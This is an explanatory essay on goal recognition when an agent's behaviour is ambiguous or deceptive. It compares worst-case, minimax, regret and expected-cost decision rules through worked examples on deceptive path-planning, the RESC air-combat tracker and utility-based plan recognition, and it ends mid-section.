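# Assuming the worst about an agent's goal when its behaviour is ambiguous or deceptive

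## Ambiguous behaviour, deception and the rule of assuming the worst

Goal recognition means working out what an agent wants to achieve by watching what it does. Both the agent and the observer may be people, vehicles or programs. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, begin with the example of an airport surveillance system that picks up a person of interest at the terminal entrance and has to raise a flag if that person is heading for one particular boarding gate. For much of the walk, the footage is not enough to decide this, because a traveller halfway down the concourse could be heading for any gate at the far end. A candidate goal is one that fits everything observed so far, and behaviour is ambiguous when it fits two or more candidate goals about equally well.

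The observer often has to act before the ambiguity is resolved. It can act on the most probable goal, or weigh each goal's probability against the harm that goal would cause. It can also make the worst-case assumption, treating the agent as pursuing the candidate goal that would harm the observer most, however improbable that goal is. This assumption has some appeal when the agent may have created the ambiguity on purpose. It also leads to false alarms, in which the observer treats a harmless agent as dangerous.

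### Three settings for goal recognition

How much an observer can learn from behaviour depends on the agent's attitude to being watched. *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered's survey of the assumptions behind goal-recognition systems, uses a classification that goes back to the computer scientist Sandra Carberry. In keyhole recognition, the agent does not know about the observer, or knows but does not change its behaviour. In intended recognition, the agent cooperates by trying to make its purpose plain, like a driver who signals well before a turn. In adversarial recognition, the agent obstructs the observer by obscuring its goal or suggesting a false one.

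Masters and Vered list keyhole recognition as the default, which seems to apply when researchers do not specify a setting. They use "naive" for an observer who always assumes this setting. But an observer may be unable to tell which setting it is in. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues point out that almost any behaviour may turn out in retrospect to have been adversarial, since a successful deception comes to light, if at all, only after the agent has reached its unexpected goal. Their example of plain ambiguity is a cook boiling water, who may be about to make pasta or boil an egg, though a cook with something to hide would boil the water in the same way.

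### From costs to probabilities

Older goal-recognition programs compared observed actions with a library of stored plans. Since 2009 many researchers have followed Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner, who replaced the library with a planner, a program that computes the most efficient way to reach any goal. They assume the agent is rational in the limited sense that it prefers more efficient routes. They therefore judge a goal more likely when the agent's movements bring it closer to that goal, and less likely when those movements would be a detour on the way there.

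Masters and colleagues use a compact version of this idea for environments in which the observer sees every step. Let s be the place where the agent started, n the place where it is now, and cost(x, g) the cost of the cheapest route from x to goal g. With equal priors, meaning that the observer thought all the goals equally likely at the outset, the posterior of each goal is

P(g) ∝ exp(−[cost(n, g) − cost(s, g)])

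and the observer divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting cost(s, g) stops a goal from looking likely merely because it lay near the start. The formula has no term for the route that the agent took from s to n. The cost already spent is the same whichever goal the agent has, so it would multiply every goal's weight by the same factor and cancel in the division. Two agents who reach the same street corner, one directly and one after an hour of wandering, get the same posterior.

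Suppose the agent walks through a grid of streets where each block costs 1. Goal A is eight blocks north and four west of the start, and goal B is eight north and four east, so each is 12 blocks away. The agent walks eight blocks due north. A and B are now both 4 blocks away, so the cost difference is 4 − 12 = −8 for each, and each has a posterior of 0.5. The observer has watched two-thirds of the journey without learning anything about which goal the agent is heading for. If the agent then walks one block west, A is 3 blocks away and B is 5. The weights become e⁹ and e⁷, a ratio of about 7.4 to 1, and the posterior of A rises to 0.88. A second block west raises it to 0.98.

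How fast the posterior moves is partly a modelling choice. Masters and Sardina, who use a slightly different curve, multiply the cost difference by a constant β that expresses how closely the observer expects the agent to keep to low-cost routes. With β at 0.1 in the formula above, the first block west would raise the posterior of A only to 0.55. A figure such as 0.88 therefore reflects both evidence about the agent and a prior assumption that it is efficient, which an agent willing to waste effort can exploit.

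### Hiding one goal and faking another

Eight blocks north is the start of a shortest route to either goal, so the agent on the grid was not trying to deceive anyone. An agent that does want to deceive can either hide its true goal or fake another one. *Deceptive Path-Planning*, by Masters and Sardina, illustrates both tactics with a convoy that is escorting an important passenger to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin. If the convoy hides its true goal, some other destination looks at least as likely, and the observer does not know where to send the assassin, though she may guess right. If the convoy fakes another goal, a false destination looks likelier than the true one, and she sends him to the wrong place. Other researchers call the first tactic ambiguity and the second exaggeration.

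On the grid, an agent bound for A can hide its destination for eight blocks without lengthening its route. It could also fake by walking to B first. The posterior of B is 0.9997 when it arrives there, and the full trip to A is 20 blocks instead of 12. As Masters and Sardina remark of such routes, a human onlooker who saw the agent reach B and keep going would realise immediately that B was not the destination. An automated observer using the formula has no record of the visit and rates B more likely until the agent is back at the midpoint.

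Both tactics stop working once the agent is close enough to its true goal. Masters and Sardina show that a rival goal B can be as probable as the true goal A only while the agent's distance from A is at least half of cost(A, B) + cost(s, A) − cost(s, B), where s is the start. On the grid that is half of 8 + 12 − 12, or 4 blocks. Any closer, and A is more probable regardless of what the agent did earlier. An observer may therefore be able to wait instead of assuming a goal, provided that 4 blocks leave enough time to respond.

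Masters and Sardina also measured how much longer deception makes a path. They took 50 route-finding problems on maps from computer games, added three extra goals to each, and compared ordinary shortest paths with several kinds of deceptive path. The shortest paths had an average length of 215.9. Paths that faked another goal by visiting it first averaged 375.2, about 74 per cent more, while the best of the hiding strategies averaged 248.7, about 15 per cent more. Both kept the true goal from becoming the single most probable one at every point checked, up to the distance at which deception becomes impossible. The observer in this study could only watch, but in later work on defending two targets it can also move to block the agent.

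The same measurements also show a risk of false alarms. Halfway to the point where the true goal must stand out, 40 per cent of the ordinary shortest paths met the definition of deceptive, because some other goal was at least as probable as the true one. An observer who took ambiguity as evidence of bad intent would have suspected the agents on those paths, although they were taking the most direct route available.

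### Two versions of the worst-case assumption

When goals are tied or nearly tied in probability, the observer needs another way to choose between them. Masters and Sardina review three options that earlier researchers have tried. The observer can favour the goal with the lowest cost to the agent, the goal the agent would value most, or the goal with the greatest effect on the observer's expected cost. They call the third option a "worst case assumption", but their wording covers two different practices. An observer can rank goals by harm alone, as the air-combat program RESC does, or by posterior probability multiplied by harm, which is expected-cost ranking. Only the first is strictly a worst-case assumption, because it ignores the posterior once a goal is on the list of candidates.

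Even the strict form of the rule has two versions. L(r, g) is the observer's loss from response r when the agent's goal is g.

In the first version, the observer finds the candidate goal that would do the most harm, treats it as certain, and chooses the response with the smallest loss against it. In the second version, the observer finds the largest L(r, g) for each response over all the candidate goals, without treating any of them as certain. It then chooses the minimax response, which is the one whose largest loss is smallest.

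Committing to the most harmful goal and choosing the minimax response can lead to different decisions. For example, a museum might have a single guard, a vault where a theft would mean a loss of 100, and a gallery where it would mean a loss of 90. A guard standing at either room prevents a theft there but leaves the other open. A guard in the corridor can reach both, but late, so the loss is 40 whichever room is robbed. An observer who commits to the most harmful goal puts the guard at the vault, which leaves the gallery open to a loss of 90. The minimax response is to put the guard in the corridor, which limits the loss to 40. A thief who learns that the guard always protects the vault will rob the gallery, but learning that the guard is in the corridor gives the thief no advantage. Committing is simpler to compute, and it gives the same answer as minimax whenever the best response to the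 worst goal also limits the damage from the others. Otherwise, the agent can predict the observer's mistake and exploit it.

Both versions also depend on which goals count as candidates. In their first model, Ramírez and Geffner kept a goal only if the observed actions fit an optimal plan for reaching it. This test rules out A once the agent turns one block east on the way to B, because the trip to A would then take 14 blocks instead of 12. If the agent is faking and A is its true goal, assuming the worst about the remaining goals offers no protection against it. The exponential posterior never gives a reachable goal zero probability, so an observer who keeps every goal with a positive posterior will go on preparing for the most harmful one indefinitely. The observer must choose a cut-off between these extremes, which makes the rule depend on probabilities it was supposed to avoid.

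### An aircraft turns

A pilot sees another aircraft turn. It may be moving to attack, or it may be leaving. If the pilot evades, the loss is 30 in both cases. If the pilot carries on, the loss is 40 if the other aircraft attacks and 0 if it leaves. Three well-known decision rules use these four losses differently. The third uses regret, which is the difference between the pilot's loss and the loss under the best response to the other aircraft's actual goal.

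| Response | Loss if it attacks | Loss if it leaves | Largest loss | Regret if it attacks | Regret if it leaves | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Carry on | 40 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A pilot who follows the minimax rule compares a certain loss of 30 from evading with a possible loss of 40 from carrying on, and evades. This holds whether the probability of attack is 0.9 or one in a million, as long as an attack remains possible. A pilot who commits to the most harmful goal also evades. A pilot who minimises expected loss needs to know the probability of attack, p. Carrying on has an expected loss of 40 × p, so this pilot evades only when p is above 0.75. A pilot who minimises the largest regret carries on, because the regret is 30 for evading needlessly but only 10 for failing to evade an attack.

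These verdicts depend on the particular numbers. Let e be the loss from evading and a the loss from an unanswered attack, with no loss if the pilot carries on and the aircraft leaves. The minimax pilot evades whenever a is larger than e. The expected-loss pilot evades when the probability of attack, p, is larger than e/a. The regret pilot evades when a is more than twice e, as an expected-loss pilot would with p fixed at one half. If the loss from an unanswered attack were 1,000 instead of 40, the regret pilot would evade as well, and the expected-loss pilot would evade at any probability above 0.03. The three rules disagree most when the loss from defending is nearly as large as the harm it prevents.

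Abraham Wald introduced the minimax rule to statistics. He dated his first outline of the theory to 1939 and had connected it with John von Neumann's theory of games by 1945. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considers an experimenter who must choose a procedure without knowing which probability distribution governs the data. A minimax solution is the procedure with the smallest maximum risk over all the distributions that might be true. Wald thought it reasonable in general when the experimenter has no prior probabilities or does not know them. He admitted that the analogy with a game is imperfect, since one can hardly claim that Nature wants the experimenter to lose, but he found it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did.

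That admission matters less in the adversarial setting, because there may well be an opponent. Wald explains why minimax strategies are attractive there. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss and each has finitely many options, both players can adopt minimax strategies, randomising if necessary, and neither can then do better by discovering the other's strategy. Such a pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The argument assumes that the agent's gain is the observer's loss, but a smuggler who wants to slip past a patrol boat has no particular wish to sink it. A captain who prepares for a sinking is therefore planning for an opponent with a different goal.

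Wald also proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax solution minimises expected loss for some set of prior probabilities, the least favourable one. For the pilot, the least favourable priors put the probability of attack at 0.75 or more. A pilot who always evades therefore acts like one who minimises expected loss and believes that at least three in four turning aircraft are attackers. Stating the assumption as a frequency makes it easier to check against experience.

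The regret rule comes from a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage, *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. It subtracts losses that the observer could not have avoided, such as 30 of the 40 that the pilot loses in an attack. Like the minimax rule, it does not use probabilities. By 1954 Savage was defending the maximisation of expected utility instead.

### Improbable outcomes and corrupted probabilities

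The best-known objection to the minimax rule comes from a dispute about justice. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people choosing the principles of their society, without knowing what place they would have in it, would follow maximin, the rule of making the worst possible outcome as good as possible. Maximising the smallest gain is the same as minimising the largest loss (Hubin, *Minimizing Maximin*). Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied with an example in which you live in New York and must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which you can take only if you fly there the next day. The plane might crash and kill you, which is worse than having a poor job, so under maximin you must stay, however safe the flight and however much you want the better job, and by the same reasoning you could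 never cross a street.

Harsanyi objects that maximin makes the choice depend entirely on very unlikely outcomes, regardless of how unlikely they are. He grants that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but argues that it does so only when maximising expected utility would give the same or nearly the same advice. *Maximin*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, comes to the related conclusion that in public policy the rule generally reduces well-being, though it is attractive under certain conditions, one being that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

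The turning aircraft example shows how large the waste can be. Suppose that one in every 1,000 turning aircraft is attacking. Over 1,000 encounters, a pilot who always evades loses 30,000, and a pilot who never evades loses 40. Always evading saves 10 in the one real attack but loses 30 in each of the 999 false alarms.

Defenders of the worst-case assumption can reply that the risk Harsanyi's traveller faces doesn't depend on what he believes. Airliners do not crash more often because passengers trust the accident statistics, but a deceptive agent can manipulate the evidence from which the observer calculates probabilities. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, describe strategic deception as an explicit attempt to manipulate what an opponent takes to be real. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, observed that earlier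 recognisers assumed the agent would not actively resist recognition, and that with hostile agents an observer must question even the validity of the reports it receives. In one of their examples, the observer sees a hacker break into a computer and then finds the event logs deleted. Their program allows for up to three unobserved actions, constructs nine possible sequences of events, and calculates that theft and vandalism are equally likely.

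An attacker can keep an expected-loss pilot from reacting by holding the posterior probability of attack below 0.75. A tie like this is enough, because at 0.5 the pilot carries on. An agent that fakes its goal can lower the probability much further, as in the walk to B, where the posterior probability of the true goal fell to 0.0003.

The reply is sound, but it counts mainly against an observer who takes behaviour at face value. Suppose that attackers learn to turn exactly as departing aircraft do. The turn then carries no information, and the pilot must decide as if there had been no observations at all, a situation that the control theorist João Hespanha described. The pilot can still use the base rate. If one turning aircraft in a thousand attacks, perfect mimicry does not make attacks any more common, and carrying on is still by far the better choice. The equal priors in the cost-based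 formula leave out this base rate, because with two candidate goals they set the probability of attack at one half before anything has happened.

The worst-case assumption is easier to justify when the observer does not know the base rate, or when the agent controls it. Once enemies learn that a pilot never evades, attacks may stop being rare. With the losses given above, the pilot could then lose at most an extra 10 per encounter by carrying on rather than evading, which hardly justifies a defence that loses 30 each time it is unnecessary. If an unanswered attack meant a loss of 1,000, the extra loss would be 970, and the same defence would be well worth it.

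A manipulator can also exploit an observer who always assumes the worst, without disguising or even planning an attack. Each time an aircraft makes a harmless turn in view of the minimax pilot, that pilot loses 30, and the aircraft can turn again.

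## An air-combat program that assumes the most harmful manoeuvre

In *RESC*, Tambe and Rosenbloom (1995) built a worst-case assumption into an automated fighter pilot that has to interpret an opponent's turns during a simulated air battle. RESC, short for REal-time Situated Commitments, is the part of the program that works out what the opposing pilot is doing. The battles take place in ModSAF, a commercially developed simulator that had already been used in a military exercise with expert human pilots. In the main example, pilot D is the observer and pilot L is the agent. Both are programs trying to shoot each other down.

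L reacts to D's moves, whereas an agent walking to a fixed destination follows much the same route whatever the observer does. D also has little time, because it may be unable to evade a missile if it recognises the launch too late. RESC therefore commits to one interpretation of L's behaviour straight away, instead of calculating a posterior probability for every candidate goal. It uses that interpretation to predict L's next action, and changes the interpretation if the prediction fails.

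### Running a model of the opponent

D's own behaviour comes from a hierarchy of operators, which are units of behaviour such as "intercept" or "run away", each with a condition for ending it. The top operator is to carry out the mission, which for D means protecting its home base for a given period. To do this, D can follow its flight plan, run away or intercept L. If it intercepts, it has to use a missile, which first requires reaching a firing position. The hierarchy continues down to an operator that keeps the aircraft on its heading.

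To track L, D runs a second hierarchy of operators like its own, but with L's heading, position and presumed weapons. D cannot turn L's aircraft, so it uses the lowest operator in this hierarchy to predict a turn and compares the prediction with the radar picture. If L turns as predicted, D keeps the whole chain of operators above the turn as its account of what L is doing. The method requires D to have an accurate model of the manoeuvres available to L, which Tambe and Rosenbloom ensure in their example by giving both pilots the same set.

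### A missile that does not appear on radar

The aircraft start 50 miles apart, so each pilot can see the other only on radar. L turns onto a collision course, a heading on which the two aircraft would eventually meet. Pilots often use this heading to get within missile range, and D infers that L may be doing so. D then turns 15 degrees to the right, and L turns 15 degrees to the left to stay on a collision course.

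Once in range, L points its aircraft at D and fires a radar-guided missile. D's radar shows L's turn but not the missile. D uses its model to interpret the turn as the last step before a launch. When L is pointing straight at D, an operator for pushing the fire button replaces the one for pointing at the target. D then adds a missile to its record of the situation and marks its likelihood as low.

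The model now predicts that L will turn partly away. Pilots typically make this turn, called an fpole turn, after firing, because it slows the two aircraft's approach to each other while the radar continues to guide the missile. L turns 35 degrees away, as predicted, and D changes the missile's likelihood to high. D evades only then, by turning to fly at 90 degrees to the direction of L's aircraft. This beam turn makes D's aircraft invisible to L's Doppler radar, so the missile loses its guidance and becomes harmless.

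D is less cautious in this scenario than a minimax pilot who evades whenever another aircraft turns. It reads the first turn as preparation for a launch but doesn't evade until a second turn supports that reading. The delay uses up part of the missile's flight time, but it keeps D from reacting to every aircraft that happens to point at it. D can still react to a bluff. If L pointed at D and then turned 35 degrees away without firing, D's radar would show the same two turns, and D would make the same beam turn.

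### Choosing between attack and retreat

When L begins to turn towards D, there are at least three possible explanations. L may be lining up to fire, starting a 180-degree turn to run away, or following its flight plan. The flight-plan explanation is more likely if L's radar has a short range and has not detected D.

RESC shortens the list of explanations before choosing one. D leaves out any operator that the observations contradict, such as an fpole turn to the left when L is turning right. D also ignores small deviations that make no difference to its own goals. Simulated aircraft often drift off their intended headings, so D disregards up to 5 degrees of deviation when it checks whether L is pointing at D.

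If more than one explanation remains, D can use what Tambe and Rosenbloom call a worst-case strategy, which selects the remaining operator that would do D the most harm. Between "run away" and "intercept", it selects "intercept". An intercepting pilot has to use a missile, which requires pointing at the target. D therefore predicts that L will stop turning once it is pointing at D, whereas a pilot who was running away would keep turning.

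D also assumes the worst about L's equipment. If it does not know which missiles and radar L is carrying, it assumes the most powerful ones that L's aircraft can carry. This affects D's predictions throughout the battle, because the range of L's missile determines when D expects L to fire.

In both uses, D treats the most harmful possibility as true instead of looking for the minimax response. It also ignores how probable each explanation is, which *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2007) later criticised.

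### Are hostile pilots likely to do the most harmful thing?

Tambe and Rosenbloom justify the strategy by saying that an opponent in a hostile environment is likely to choose the most harmful manoeuvre. This is a claim about probability, although the strategy does not use probabilities. If the claim is true, an observer who always chose the most probable explanation would also choose "intercept", and the worst-case strategy would just be a faster way to reach the same answer. The two methods give different answers only when the most harmful manoeuvre is not the most probable one, and in those cases the claim gives D no reason to assume the worst.

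Such cases occur in Tambe and Rosenbloom's examples. In one, L is turning to run away, and the turn happens to take it past D's direction. In another, L is making a beam turn, which is a defensive manoeuvre. An opponent whose radar has not detected D cannot be choosing its manoeuvres to harm D. D's conduct in the missile scenario is also evidence against the claim, since D is as hostile to L as L is to D, yet it turns aside when it infers that a missile has been fired. A fighter pilot has to survive as well as attack, so hostility makes an attack more probable, but not always the most probable explanation of a turn.

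*The Role of Agent-Modeling in Agent Robustness* (Kaminka, Tambe and Hopper, 1998) gives a better justification. It explains that RESC commits to the most threatening interpretation, even when another is more likely, so that the pilot can respond to the worst possible threat first. This argument depends on one mistake being much more harmful than the other. If D mistakes a retreat for an attack, it may manoeuvre needlessly and miss the chance to chase L, but if it mistakes an attack for a retreat, it may chase L and be too late to evade a missile.

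The difference in harm can justify assuming an attack even when attacks are uncommon, as it did for the expected-loss pilot when an unanswered attack was very harmful. But this is an argument for weighing harm against probability, and it supports the worst-case strategy only while the probability of attack stays above the threshold at which evading has the lower expected loss. D cannot detect when the probability falls below that threshold.

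The risks are also different when the observer may be watching its own side. Kaminka and colleagues worked on a system for identifying groups of moving vehicles, some of which could be friendly or neutral. They judged that RESCteam, a version of RESC for tracking teams, would be hazardous for this task because it too readily rules out explanations that fit what it observes. A formation might fit either enemy tanks or friendly anti-aircraft vehicles, and an observer that settles on enemy tanks could attack its own forces.

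For this task they developed RESL, which replaces the "Commitments" in RESC's full name with "Least-commitments". It keeps every explanation that matches the observations, so that another source of evidence, such as a camera, can help decide between them. In a preliminary experiment, RESL used only a vehicle's speed and reported that the vehicle could be a tank or an anti-aircraft vehicle. When the vehicle sped up or slowed down, only one explanation still matched. Kaminka and colleagues point out that a target-identification system often has time to wait for such a change, while a pilot under attack does not.

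### Repairing a wrong commitment

A pilot that commits quickly will often be wrong, so RESC needs a quick way to recover. Suppose L turns towards D and D selects "intercept", but L is running away. At first L's behaviour matches D's prediction, because L is turning in the expected direction. The prediction fails when L points at D and then keeps turning.

D responds by removing operators from its model of L one at a time, starting at the bottom. It removes the turn, then the operator for pointing at the target, and so on up the chain. It may try alternatives, but it discards any that do not match what L is doing now. Eventually it replaces "intercept" with "run away". This operator predicts that L will turn towards its home base, which matches the radar picture, so D stops searching.

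Tambe and Rosenbloom call this method single-state backtracking because D tests the alternatives only against the current state of the battle. Ordinary backtracking could return to the moment when L began its turn, reconstruct the situation at that time, and reconsider the possible operators at each later step. The number of combinations could grow very quickly. D avoids this search. The aircraft keep moving while D looks for an explanation, and it considers only the operators that are still relevant to their latest positions. D can also continue its own manoeuvres before it has finished repairing its model of L.

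Backtracking makes the worst-case strategy less dangerous when D is wrong about L's goal. D drops "run away" when it selects "intercept", but it can bring "run away" back as soon as L's behaviour stops matching "intercept".

The repair does not undo everything D inferred from its mistake. In a second example, L is making a beam turn, but D at first interprets it as the fpole turn that follows a launch and infers that L has fired a missile. When L keeps turning, D's prediction fails, and D backtracks until it finds the operator for a beam turn. D keeps the inferred missile in its record, however, because it cannot tell whether L fired and then changed to a beam turn or was making a beam turn all along.

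Continuing to assume that L fired a missile does no harm in this example. An aircraft that has turned 90 degrees for a beam turn cannot guide a radar-guided missile, so D infers that any missile L fired has lost its guidance. D ends up in the same position as if it had recognised the beam turn from the start. If the missile could guide itself, however, D would have to choose between continuing to evade a missile that might not exist and ignoring one that might be about to hit it.

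Backtracking also occurs only after a prediction fails. If L's flight plan happens to put it on a collision course, its behaviour matches what D would expect from an intercepting pilot. D could keep treating L as an attacker for as long as L held that heading.

### Turning to provoke a reaction

Tambe and Rosenbloom acknowledge that the worst-case strategy can make D too pessimistic. If D applied the strategy to everything, it would have to assume, for example, that L had already detected it, was carrying the best available weapons and intended to use them. D's only option in that case, they write, would be to run away. D could not protect its home base if it ran away from every such opponent.

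D therefore uses the strategy selectively, typically when it must resolve an ambiguity quickly and has no other way to do so. It doesn't automatically assume that L's radar has detected it, even though that would be the worst case. If L turns onto a collision course, D can infer that L has seen it. But if L is already on one, L has no need to turn, so D cannot tell whether L has detected it or is on that heading by chance.

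To find out, D can turn 15 to 20 degrees in a random direction. This takes L off the collision course, so L must also turn to get back on one. If L turns to follow, D has its answer. The 15-degree turns early in the missile scenario are an example. Tambe and Rosenbloom call this method active because D does something to produce new evidence, whereas the worst-case strategy is passive because it uses only the evidence D already has.

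The active method gives D a reason to change its mind in either direction, but a reaction from L is better evidence than no reaction. L might hold its heading because it has not seen D. It might also have seen D and decided not to follow, either because it has no interest in a collision course or because it is concealing what it knows to deceive D.

Testing L can also interfere with D's other goals. A turn of 15 to 20 degrees, for example, may spoil D's attempt to fire a missile. Tambe and Rosenbloom found such conflicts difficult to resolve in general, and they limited D to a fixed set of test manoeuvres that human experts had supplied. The two methods suit different stages of a battle. While the aircraft are far apart, D may be able to risk a test turn to learn whether L has seen it. Once L may have fired, a test that delays the beam turn could be more dangerous than a needless evasion.

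### Experiments with RESC

In their first set of experiments, Tambe and Rosenbloom measured how often D's predictions about its opponents failed. At most 17 per cent of the operators that D used for tracking were involved in failed matches. They counted only the operators at the bottom of the hierarchy, where the failure occurred. D could generally backtrack and respond in time.

The 17 per cent figure shows that D's commitments, whether pessimistic or not, usually matched the radar picture, but it is not a false-alarm rate. A prediction can fail for reasons unrelated to the worst-case strategy, such as L changing its plan halfway through a turn. False alarms can also occur without a failed match, as when an opponent on a chance collision course keeps behaving as an attacker would.

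When D faced four opponents at once, it could not track them all in time, and they shot it down. Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich's *Some Challenges in Tracking Agent Teams* examines this problem in a scenario where four aircraft split into two pairs to attack D from both sides, a tactic called a pincer. When D ran a separate model of each opponent, it spent 71 per cent of its time on tracking and 28 per cent on deciding its own actions, and it still failed to recognise the pincer. With RESCteam, which runs a single model of the whole team, D spent 18 per cent of its time on tracking and 7 per cent on deciding its actions. It spent the rest waiting for its manoeuvres to take effect.

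RESCteam still uses the worst-case assumption, but relies on it less. It first prefers explanations in which the number of roles equals the number of groups the opponents have formed. A pincer has two roles, one for each side, so it fits a team that has split into two groups. If several explanations still fit, RESCteam chooses between them using rules of thumb, one of which is to assume the worst about an opponent. Tracking time improved because RESCteam modelled the opponents together. D could not have worked out that four aircraft were cooperating by assuming the worst about each one separately.

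In a second set of experiments, Tambe and Rosenbloom had D fight ModSAF's own automated pilots, which follow more rigid rules. D generally recognised their manoeuvres and responded in time. In one scenario, however, D's worst-case assumption about its opponent's missiles differed substantially from their actual capabilities, and D failed to track its opponent correctly.

This failure shows that pessimism about weapons can make behaviour harder to predict. If D assumes that L's missile has a longer range than it does, D will expect L to fire while L is still flying closer. When L does not turn to fire, D may conclude that L is doing something other than attacking. D's worst case can also be too optimistic, because D can only assume the worst among the missiles it knows about. If L has a better one, it may arrive sooner than D expects.

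Tambe and Rosenbloom left the problem of inaccurate models for future work. *Adaptive Agent Tracking in Real-World Multiagent Domains* (Tambe and colleagues, 1998) addresses it with a method called DEFT, which compares successful and failed attempts at tracking and looks for features that distinguish them. The observer then uses those features to revise its model of the opponent. Tambe and colleagues tested key parts of DEFT in simulated air combat. An observer that learns this way can replace a worst-case guess about an opponent with an estimate based on experience, but it must first survive its early failures.

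Tambe and Rosenbloom describe no runs that compare the worst-case strategy with another way of resolving ambiguity. D's successes depended on all of RESC, including its model of L, its backtracking and its test manoeuvres, so the worst-case strategy's own contribution is unmeasured. An experimenter could measure it by running the same battles with a version of D that selects the most probable operator, keeping everything else unchanged. The experimenter would have to count needless evasions and missed chances to attack as well as aircraft lost, and would have to include opponents that often run away, because the two versions of D would tend to make the same choices against opponents that always attacked.

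## Ranking suspicions by probability times harm

RESC picks the most harmful explanation of an opponent's turn, even if it is improbable, while most other plan-recognition programs pick the most probable explanation regardless of harm. In 2007 Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka combined probability and harm in utility-based plan recognition. Their method uses expected-cost ranking, which orders the explanations that fit the observations by posterior probability multiplied by harm.

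A sequence of Unix commands that usually serves an ordinary purpose can also be part of a plan to take down the computer system. A recogniser that reports only the most likely purpose will not warn of the attack. The observer could ask for every explanation and weigh the harm afterwards, but Avrahami-Zilberbrand (2009), in *Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition*, notes that producing the full list takes a lot of computation. Many recognisers therefore return only a few explanations, such as the three most likely, and a rare attack may not be among them. Utility-based plan recognition avoids this by calculating the harm inside the recogniser.

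### A plan library with costs on its edges

The method uses a plan library, a graph of what an agent might do. Some edges connect a plan to the steps that make it up, and others connect a step to the next one. An explanation is a path from the top of this hierarchy down to a single step, such as "walking with a bag, now stopping". It describes what the agent is currently doing, but not necessarily its final goal.

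A symbolic recogniser first compares each observation with the conditions for every step in the library, such as the agent's position or speed, and labels each matching step with the time of the observation. It then extends these labels up the hierarchy and drops any explanation that does not fit the earlier observations. It keeps all the others without ranking them.

A second program ranks the remaining explanations. Every edge has a probability that the agent will take it and a value for the harm to the observer if the agent does. The agent can move to the next step, interrupt what it is doing, or begin a new plan, and each of these moves has its own probability and harm value. A negative harm value means that the observer gains.

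After each observation, the score of an explanation X is

score(X) = Σ P(W) × P(X | W) × U(X | W)

where the sum covers every explanation W that fitted the previous observation. P(W) is the probability of W at that time, P(X | W) is the probability that an agent doing W would move on to X, and U(X | W) is the cost of that move to the observer. If the move involves several edges, the program multiplies their probabilities and adds their costs. The explanation with the highest score ranks first. The formula assumes that the agent's next step depends only on its current one, so the program does not need to store a longer history.

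The simplest way to calculate these scores would be to trace a route from every earlier explanation to every current one. In a library of N steps, there may be N² such routes for each observation, so in the worst case the running time for T observations grows in proportion to N²T.

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka found that many of these routes overlap. Suppose that steps C and E both fitted the last observation and both belong to plan B, which is part of a larger plan A. The current observation fits G, another part of A. An agent doing either C or E has to leave B, return to A and start G. The simple method would trace this whole route twice. The faster method combines the results for C and E at B and traces the rest of the route once. It visits each step only once on the way up the hierarchy, then carries the results down through at most D levels, where D is the depth of the library. This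 reduces the running time to O(NDT). For a library with 1,000 steps and five levels, the work per observation falls from on the order of a million operations to 5,000.

### A passenger bends down

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's first example is a simulated airport passenger. The observer wants to know whether she will leave a bag behind, but cannot see whether she is carrying one. The two possibilities each have a probability of 0.5 while she walks and when she stops.

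Then she bends down. She may be putting down a bag or picking one up. The library gives a probability of 0.2 that a passenger who has stopped with a bag will put it down, and 0.3 that one who has stopped without a bag will pick one up. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.1 and 0.15, and dividing by their total gives posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6. The harm to the observer is 10 if she is putting a bag down and 0 if she is picking one up.

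| Explanation | Posterior | Cost to the observer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bag down | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Picking a bag up | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who goes by probability concludes that she is picking up a bag. Expected-cost ranking puts the other explanation first.

In a longer run, the passenger walks, stops, bends and walks on. The most probable explanation of the last few observations is that she still has her bag, because most passengers keep theirs. The explanation with the highest expected harm is that she is walking away without it. Both rankings use the same probabilities, so they differ only because of the harm an abandoned bag could cause.

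This example shows how the calculation works, but it is not evidence that the method detects abandoned bags. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka generated the observations from the library, and they did not measure how often a passenger who ranks as suspicious has left something. The library has no step for tying a shoelace, so the program would have to classify a passenger tying one as putting down a bag or picking one up, and it would rank putting down a bag first.

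### Drivers who change lanes repeatedly

A driver who keeps zigzagging between lanes is dangerous, but one who changes lanes once or twice may not be. The score covers only the latest move, so Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka added up the highest expected cost at each observation in their driving test. They divided a two-lane road into cells and gave each diagonal move between lanes a cost of 10 and all other moves a cost of 0.

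They simulated 100 zigzagging drivers and 100 safe ones, with 20 observations of each. On average, one observation in ten gave the wrong lane. The program declared a driver dangerous if the total cost was above a threshold. It flagged many safe drivers when the threshold was low and missed dangerous ones when it was high. At a threshold of 50, it flagged all 100 dangerous drivers and only one safe driver.

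This result is less conclusive than it looks. The threshold of 50 was chosen using the error rates on these same 200 drivers, so it might do worse on new ones. One false alarm among 100 safe drivers is also too few to measure the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be 5 per cent. The test also had equal numbers of safe and dangerous drivers. If only one driver in 1,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean flagging about ten safe drivers for every dangerous one.

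### When the harmless explanation costs nothing

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka criticise RESC for ignoring probability and for choosing arbitrarily among equally bad explanations. They claim that their own method can ignore a harmful explanation if it is improbable enough.

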